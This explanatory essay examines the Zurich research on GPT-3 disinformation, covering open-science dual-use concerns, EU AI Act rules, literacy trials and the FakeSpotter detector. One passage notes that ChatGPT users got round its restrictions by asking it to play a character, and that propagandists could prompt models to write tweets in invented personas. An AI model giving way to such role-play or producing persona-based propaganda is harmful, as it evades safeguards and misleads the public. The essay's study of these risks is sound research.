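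One reasonable argument for acting sooner, though, is that some decisions can't be reversed. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall one that people have downloaded. If governments wait for proof of harm before setting rules for releasing such models, the rules may come too late to matter. This is probably the best way to understand Spitale's "point of no return", although he was speaking about the pace of development in general. The argument supports early rules on release more than early rules on training data, which a developer can change in its next model.

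### How open the research should be

The Zurich team published the data, code and intermediate materials from its experiment. Spitale, one of the university's Open Science Ambassadors, said in the University of Zurich's press release that open science was "vital for fostering transparency and accountability in research". He thought open science was even more important for this study because it let others assess the evidence about the risks of AI.

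But the materials included a program for generating disinformation. A year later, in *Disruptive Technologies and Open Science*, Spitale, Germani and Biller-Andorno (2024) wrote that someone could easily weaponise the program. They had begun to doubt the principle that research should be "as open as possible", and regarded openness as a means to other ends, with no moral value of its own.

One reason was an earlier project on Italian Telegram groups that opposed the country's COVID-19 certificate. The team had published code that analysed the messages and anonymised the users. Someone could alter it to track individual dissidents instead. The researchers had also left some findings out of their paper, including how to use the frequency and tone of messages to predict protests or identify potential leaders inclined to violence.

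To decide which technologies need special care, they proposed a grid with two scales.

The first is scalability, or how widely a technology could spread. It depends on the cost of developing and running it, the materials and energy it needs, and whether society accepts it. Nuclear fusion scores low, while software that runs on existing computers scores high. A flaw in a highly scalable technology is hard to contain because so many copies exist.

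The second is the size of the paradigm shift, meaning how far the technology departs from what came before. A lithium-ion battery with more capacity is a small shift, and a miniature portable electricity generator would be a larger one. Larger shifts bring more unforeseen uses, which makes dual use more likely, meaning that the same technology serves both beneficial and harmful ends.

Technologies that score high on both scales count as disruptive. The authors modelled the grid on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's grid for existential risks, which sorts risks by scope and severity. They acknowledged that a technology's place on their grid depends on when and where someone assesses it. They set no threshold on either scale, so two careful reviewers could classify the same project differently.

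Spitale and colleagues proposed that open research on a disruptive technology must satisfy three ethical principles. It should support the survival of the human species, including the ecosystems on which people depend. It should improve the human condition, guided by the United Nations' 17 Sustainable Development Goals. It should also democratise technology and knowledge, so that the benefits do not go only to a few. They ruled out trading one principle against another, so work that fails any of the three should not go ahead as open science. Funders could still support it, but the researchers should not release the results openly.

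The third principle makes this rule hard to apply. Withholding knowledge nearly always makes access to it less democratic, while releasing it may threaten the other two principles. Someone has to weigh these considerations against each other, which the rule forbids. The authors seem to allow some weighing when they discuss an AI tool for medical diagnosis, saying that conflicts between open access and privacy need a "nuanced approach".

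Spitale and his co-authors wanted researchers to assess the risks before starting a project and suggested that existing ethics boards could decide whether its results were suitable for open release. But a project that looked harmless can produce a dangerous result by accident. The decision would then fall to the individual researcher, so they recommended more training in research ethics.

Spitale and his co-authors used the 2023 experiment as an example but gave no verdict on it, so it is unclear how it would fare. They compared academics to "white-hat" hackers, who expose flaws in software so that its makers can fix them, and argued that open science can help society prepare for the risks it reveals. The comparison works reasonably well. They described the program as very simple, so withholding it would hardly have slowed a propagandist with access to GPT-3, and publishing it let other researchers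 check a widely reported result. The decision would be harder if the code gave people an ability they could not easily get elsewhere.

The same reasoning complicates the proposal to publish training datasets. Open data lets outsiders examine a model for bias and falsehoods, but it also helps anyone with enough computing power to train another model, including the malicious actors whom Spitale and his co-authors expected to escape regulation. If openness is only a means, each release needs its own justification, and the call to publish datasets of every size and complexity leaves little room for deciding case by case.

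### The law and the models in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act has put a limited version of some of these ideas into law. It requires developers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, to publish a summary of the content they used for training. This falls well short of what the Zurich authors wanted, because a developer can comply without releasing the dataset or checking whether any of it is true.

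The Act also requires companies whose systems generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a form that software can detect. Chatbots must make clear to users that they are AI, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *Made by AI?* (2026) explained shortly before the rule took effect.

An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, changed part of the timetable. The EU published it on 24 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The dates below come from the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) and the compliance site ComplianceHub.Wiki.

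| Duty | New models or systems | Those already on the market |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model rules, including the training-data summary | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI output | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

The marking duty therefore now covers older systems too, after a four-month delay, and developers of older models have until next summer to summarise their training data. The Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems by much longer, from August 2026 to December 2027 for some and from August 2027 to August 2028 for those built into products that EU safety law already covers. Germani and colleagues had hoped that development might slow to give policy time to catch up, but the EU delayed these rules instead.

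Companies that break the transparency or general-purpose model rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL. These fines penalise failure to disclose, whereas the 2024 paper had suggested making developers liable for the false statements their models produce.

The Act requires organisations to disclose when AI has written text that they publish to inform the public, but the software company Usercentrics notes an exemption for AI-assisted content that people review before publication. A European health agency that followed the Zurich model could therefore probably avoid a visible label. That may suit the agency, since labels made messages less persuasive in some of the experiments described earlier, but readers would often not know that AI had written the advice.

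Beyond what the law requires, leading developers disclose little about their training data. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 gave no details of how the company had built the dataset, and commercial developers have generally described theirs in broad categories, such as public web pages and licensed text. OLMo is an exception, and *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* used it partly because its developer has documented the training data and procedure well enough for others to replicate them. With a model like this, researchers could directly test the Zurich team's explanation for GPT-3's refusals by counting how often the training data debunks each claim.

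The same researchers also ran versions of Mistral and Llama 3 on their own computer, using a single graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory. No company had to approve their project or could monitor what they asked. They wanted to detect misleading claims in medical research, but a propagandist could use the same models just as privately. In the British experiment on election disinformation, Llama 3 was one of the two models whose text most often passed as human, although that study may have used a larger version.

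The 2023 idea of licensing models only to trusted users is now of little use. A licence can still limit access to the most capable systems, as long as their developers keep them on their own servers. But people already have models on their own computers that are probably good enough to write tweets as convincing as GPT-3's, and licensing can't restrict those.

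## Public literacy and the loss of confidence in spotting AI text

If neither companies nor governments can control every model, much depends on how well readers judge what they see. In the 2023 experiment, Spitale and his co-authors asked participants to rate their own ability to do this before and after the quiz, on a scale from 1 (very difficult) to 5 (very easy).

| Self-rated ability to recognise | Before the quiz | After the quiz |
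|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 3.05 | 3.49 |
| AI-written text | 2.69 | 1.70 |

One sentence in the paper gives 2.79 instead of 2.69, probably a misprint. Participants gave the second set of ratings before they saw their scores, so the ratings reflect how hard each task felt rather than how well they did.

### Inoculation and resignation

Spitale and colleagues suggested that inoculation theory might explain the rise in confidence about disinformation. In this theory, false claims are like a virus, and people who meet them in a critical frame of mind become better at recognising and resisting them later.

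But the quiz was a weak form of inoculation. Inoculation normally warns people that someone may try to mislead them, then refutes a weakened version of the misleading argument, as *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* explains. The quiz gave a warning of sorts but refuted nothing, and it gave no feedback until the end. It also measured a rise in confidence, which is a poor guide to skill. According to ScienceUpFirst's *An analysis of literacy differences related to the identification and dissemination*, people who rate their own critical thinking highly may struggle to recognise misinformation, while those who do well on objective tests seldom share it.

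Spitale and his co-authors proposed their own explanation, "resignation theory", for the fall in people's confidence in spotting AI text. People who face a large amount of information and cannot work out where it came from may become discouraged and stop judging it critically. They may then rely on simple cues, such as the emotions a text arouses.

The experiment did not test for resignation. Participants read only eleven tweets, and the researchers did not measure whether anyone tried less hard or judged later texts less well. They could look for early signs of resignation by checking whether participants spent less time or made more mistakes on the last few tweets than on the first few. A proper test would follow people after the quiz and compare them with a group who had never tried to guess who wrote the tweets.

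A simpler explanation for the loss of confidence is that participants noticed they were guessing. They judged the accuracy of about 85% of the tweets correctly but did no better than chance at telling whether a person or an AI had written them. Beforehand, they expected the two tasks to be about equally hard. Afterwards, they rated judging accuracy as easier and identifying authorship as much harder, which matched their results. Their loss of confidence therefore seems to be a sign of good judgement rather than of giving up.

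Spitale and his co-authors also considered whether the survey had alerted participants to what GPT-3 can do and made them more suspicious of all the tweets, including those by people. They considered the Dunning-Kruger effect too, usually understood as the tendency of people with little skill at a task to overestimate their performance. On this account, participants started out overconfident and lost motivation when the task proved harder than expected, which could have made their later answers worse. The authors preferred resignation theory because researchers disagree about whether the Dunning-Kruger effect is partly a statistical artefact. But doubts about the Dunning-Kruger effect are not evidence for resignation theory, and both explanations assume that participants tried less hard, which nobody measured.

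### Accuracy and intent instead of authorship

Spitale and his co-authors thought that courses might teach people to recognise AI text from its grammar, syntax and other linguistic markers, but they were not hopeful. Like people, GPT-3 could not tell AI-written tweets from human ones. Soon after ChatGPT appeared, users also found they could get around its restrictions by asking it to play a character. A propagandist could ask a model to invent fictional people and write tweets in the voice of each, which would make the text more varied and human. The team concluded that identifying synthetic text "might soon be a hopeless battle to fight, for both people and AIs".

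This seems inconsistent with their worry about resignation. If people can't reliably spot AI text, they lose nothing by giving up trying, provided they still ask whether the text is true.

In their 2024 paper, Germani and colleagues wrote that AI is very good at manipulation but uses the same tactics as human propagandists. Readers therefore need to be able to judge whether information is accurate and whether someone means to deceive them, whoever or whatever wrote it. These skills also help protect them against falsehoods that have nothing to do with AI.

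The other advantage of literacy is that it does not need the cooperation of AI companies. In *Effect of Critical Thinking Recommendations*, Kruijt and colleagues (2022) similarly argued that a filter on one social media platform does not help people with fake news that reaches them some other way.

Spitale told The Verge in 2023 that encouraging critical thinking was the best long-term strategy against disinformation, as Calma reported. His institute at the University of Zurich, IBME, made a similar case for literacy and resilience when the 2024 paper won a Swiss award.

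Germani and colleagues admitted that nobody yet knew how best to teach these skills. Information literacy is a changing set of abilities, and different groups may need different lessons. The team wanted researchers to find out which skills matter and test ways of teaching them. They also wanted schools and universities to add the skills to the curriculum, governments to support the work, and social media platforms to add features that help users evaluate what they read.

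They also warned that what works for text might not work for fabricated audio and video. They cited some evidence that media literacy education protects people against deepfakes, and they expected signs of an intention to manipulate to appear in any medium. But they thought teachers would probably have to adapt their methods. *Beyond textual disinformation* (2026) begins from the lack of clear evidence about how different forms of visual disinformation affect people.

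### A trial of critical-thinking lessons

The Zurich group tested the literacy proposal in a randomised trial. In *Mastering critical thinking skills* (2025), Redaelli, Biller-Andorno and colleagues, including Spitale and Germani, broke critical thinking down into six concepts that scientists use: the difference between causation and correlation, independent data, reproducibility, credible sources, experimental control and statistical significance. They reasoned that people who understood these could assess a claim without being experts on its subject.

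They recruited 3,189 people through Facebook, the paid-work platform mTurk and a university mailing list, but analysed only the 945 who finished, passed an attention check and took at least five minutes. Each participant answered 18 questions on the six concepts and judged whether each of ten tweets was accurate and whether it was a real tweet or a fabricated one.

People who understood the concepts were better at recognising misinformation. The correlation was 0.43, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The researchers called this strong, though critical-thinking scores account for only about 18% of the variation in how well people recognised misinformation. The correlation with spotting fabricated tweets was weaker, at 0.20. Of the six concepts, causation and correlation had the closest relationship with overall performance on the tweets.

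A correlation like this cannot show that critical thinking causes people to recognise misinformation. Redaelli and colleagues acknowledged that some participants may have been more attentive or better at answering survey questions. Nerantzaki and Meladianos (2026), in *The role of critical thinking and media literacy in enhancing fake news*, found a similar association among 308 university students, but their study has the same limitation.

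In the second half of the trial, the researchers randomly assigned 611 of the participants to watch videos of three to seven minutes on the concepts they had got wrong, while the other 334 watched no videos. Everyone then answered new questions and judged new tweets. Because the assignment was random, a difference between the groups could have shown that the videos had an effect.

The videos had no detectable effect. Average critical-thinking scores rose by 0.018 in the group that watched them and by 0.005 in the group that did not, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Scores for recognising misinformation fell very slightly in both groups. The result did not depend on age, education, country or how participants joined the study.

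Because the videos failed to teach the concepts, the trial provides little evidence about whether learning them would help. It does show that the concepts are hard to teach. Participants could skip the second half of each video, and those who knew the least had the most to watch. The comparison group watched no videos, so it may have been less tired when it took the second test. Redaelli and colleagues concluded that lessons should be more interactive, perhaps as games, and designed for particular audiences. They also cited evidence that students' critical thinking does not improve much over the course of their education, so adding the subject to the curriculum may not be enough.

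The trial also weakens an assumption behind the earlier proposal that trained people should check AI-written health campaigns. Brief training had no measurable effect in this trial, although The Verge's report on the 2023 study had suggested that "a little training" could make ordinary people better judges of accuracy. Professional checkers would presumably get much more training, but how much they need is unknown.

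### The structural fingerprints of disinformation

People believed GPT-3's falsehoods slightly more often than human ones, and in 2023 Spitale told Fast Company Middle East that this might have to do with how AI tools put sentences together. The group's more recent work develops the broader idea that the structure of a text can reveal an attempt to manipulate.

Redaelli, Spitale and Germani set out this idea in "The structural fingerprints of disinformation", published in *Ethics and Information Technology* in 2026. They argued that most countermeasures, including debunking and credibility labels, respond to particular falsehoods and struggle to keep up with new ones, according to a summary by DSAI, the data science and AI institute at Boğaziçi University, where Germani now also works. They proposed looking instead for patterns that recur whatever the topic.

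The reasoning is that a falsehood has to exploit human weaknesses to spread, and there are a limited number of ways to do that. In his slides for a Swiss public health meeting, *Infodemics and the challenge of misinformation for public health*, Germani (2026) borrowed a distinction from *Pinocchio* between lies with short legs and lies with long noses. A short-legged lie, such as "Fribourg is bigger than New York", will not spread far. His example of a long-nosed lie is a post about new research from "a European university" that supposedly shows lockdowns increased deaths among younger people. The post ends by asking why health authorities aren't discussing it. The reference to an unnamed university makes the claim seem authoritative, and the question suggests a cover-up.

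The framework has four layers. The examples below come from Spitale and Germani (2026), in *FakeSpotter*, who turned it into a detection tool.

| Layer | Based on | Signs of manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Linguistic | Roman Jakobson's theory of the functions of language | Emotional language, pressure on the reader, few references that support the claim |
| Narrative | Vladimir Propp's analysis of folktales | A secretive or threatening enemy, a dramatic turning point, villains who get punished |
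| Logical | Classical logic and its fallacies | Contradictions, claims that nothing could disprove, popularity offered as proof |
| Critical thinking | The group's work on critical-thinking skills | Correlation treated as causation, poor use of statistics |

FakeSpotter uses OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to score a text on 19 measures, most of them signs like these, and a simple statistical model combines the scores into an estimate of risk. Spitale and Germani built it with 764 social media posts and news articles, setting aside 153 for testing. FakeSpotter classified about 79% of the test texts correctly.

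One of the tool's 19 measures is GPT-4o mini's direct judgment of whether the text is false or misleading, so the tool does not rely on structure alone. But the structural signs do seem to improve its accuracy. The tool's final estimate differed from that direct judgment on 31 of the test texts, and the estimate was right in about 70% of those cases.

These results come from a fairly small collection of texts, and the researchers labelled most of the social media posts themselves. They have not yet systematically tested the tool on falsehoods written by AI, which may be harder to catch. The clearest sign of an accurate short text was the use of references to support its claims, but a language model can easily invent references. Spitale and Germani argue that a propagandist who removed the fingerprints would also remove much of what makes a falsehood persuasive. The British experiments on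 political conversation give some reason to doubt this, because the models persuaded people best by presenting a lot of facts and evidence, including inaccurate claims.

FakeSpotter's results do not show whether people can learn to use the framework. Teaching it publicly would also risk helping propagandists, who could use the same lessons to evade detection. Spitale and Germani withheld the most sensitive parts of the tool for this reason.

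### Outside evidence and the risk of too much doubt

The fingerprints are meant partly as material for a broader kind of inoculation. Redaelli and colleagues had objected in 2025 that inoculation works only against the content or tactics it covers, so teachers have to keep updating it. *Citizens Versus the Internet*, which supports inoculation, describes it instead as a way to give people a general ability to see through manipulation, whereas debunking deals with one topic at a time.

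The best comparison with the Zurich videos is *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022), which also tested short videos and found that they helped. They taught people to recognise five manipulation techniques: emotional language, incoherent arguments, false choices between two options, scapegoating and personal attacks. Each video warned viewers, explained how to refute the technique and then showed a harmless, funny example, such as a clip from the cartoon *Family Guy*. The video format alone therefore probably doesn't explain why the Zurich lessons failed. It may be easier to recognise a manipulation technique than to learn what statistical significance means and then apply it to a tweet.

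*Psychological inoculation can reduce susceptibility to misinformation in large rational agent networks* (2022) cites meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, as showing that inoculation is one of the most robust approaches to misinformation. But a long-term strategy also needs the effect to last. The Zurich trial tested people only once after the lessons, so even a positive result would not have shown whether it does.

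Spitale and Germani cite Hoes and colleagues (2024), who found that prominent interventions against misinformation reduced belief in false claims but also made people more sceptical of accurate ones.

In the 2023 experiment, too much doubt was a bigger problem than too much belief. Participants rejected 22% of the true tweets and accepted 9% of the false ones. A quiz about disinformation probably makes people more suspicious than usual, but a course about it might have the same effect.

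The balance is worse outside a quiz, where most of what people read is true. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 posts are false. A lesson that helps readers reject another 10% of the false posts lets them catch five more. But if it also makes them reject another 1% of the true posts, they wrongly dismiss nine or ten. FakeSpotter has the same problem. At its error rates for short texts, it would flag about 40 of the false posts and about 200 of the true ones.

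In 2023, Germani told Fox News, in *AI appears more human on social media than actual humans*, that people should evaluate information critically and also trust reliable sources. A trial of literacy teaching therefore needs to report separately how often people accept true claims and how often they reject false ones. Redaelli and colleagues counted both kinds of mistake but combined them in a single score, which would stay the same if a lesson replaced one kind with the other.
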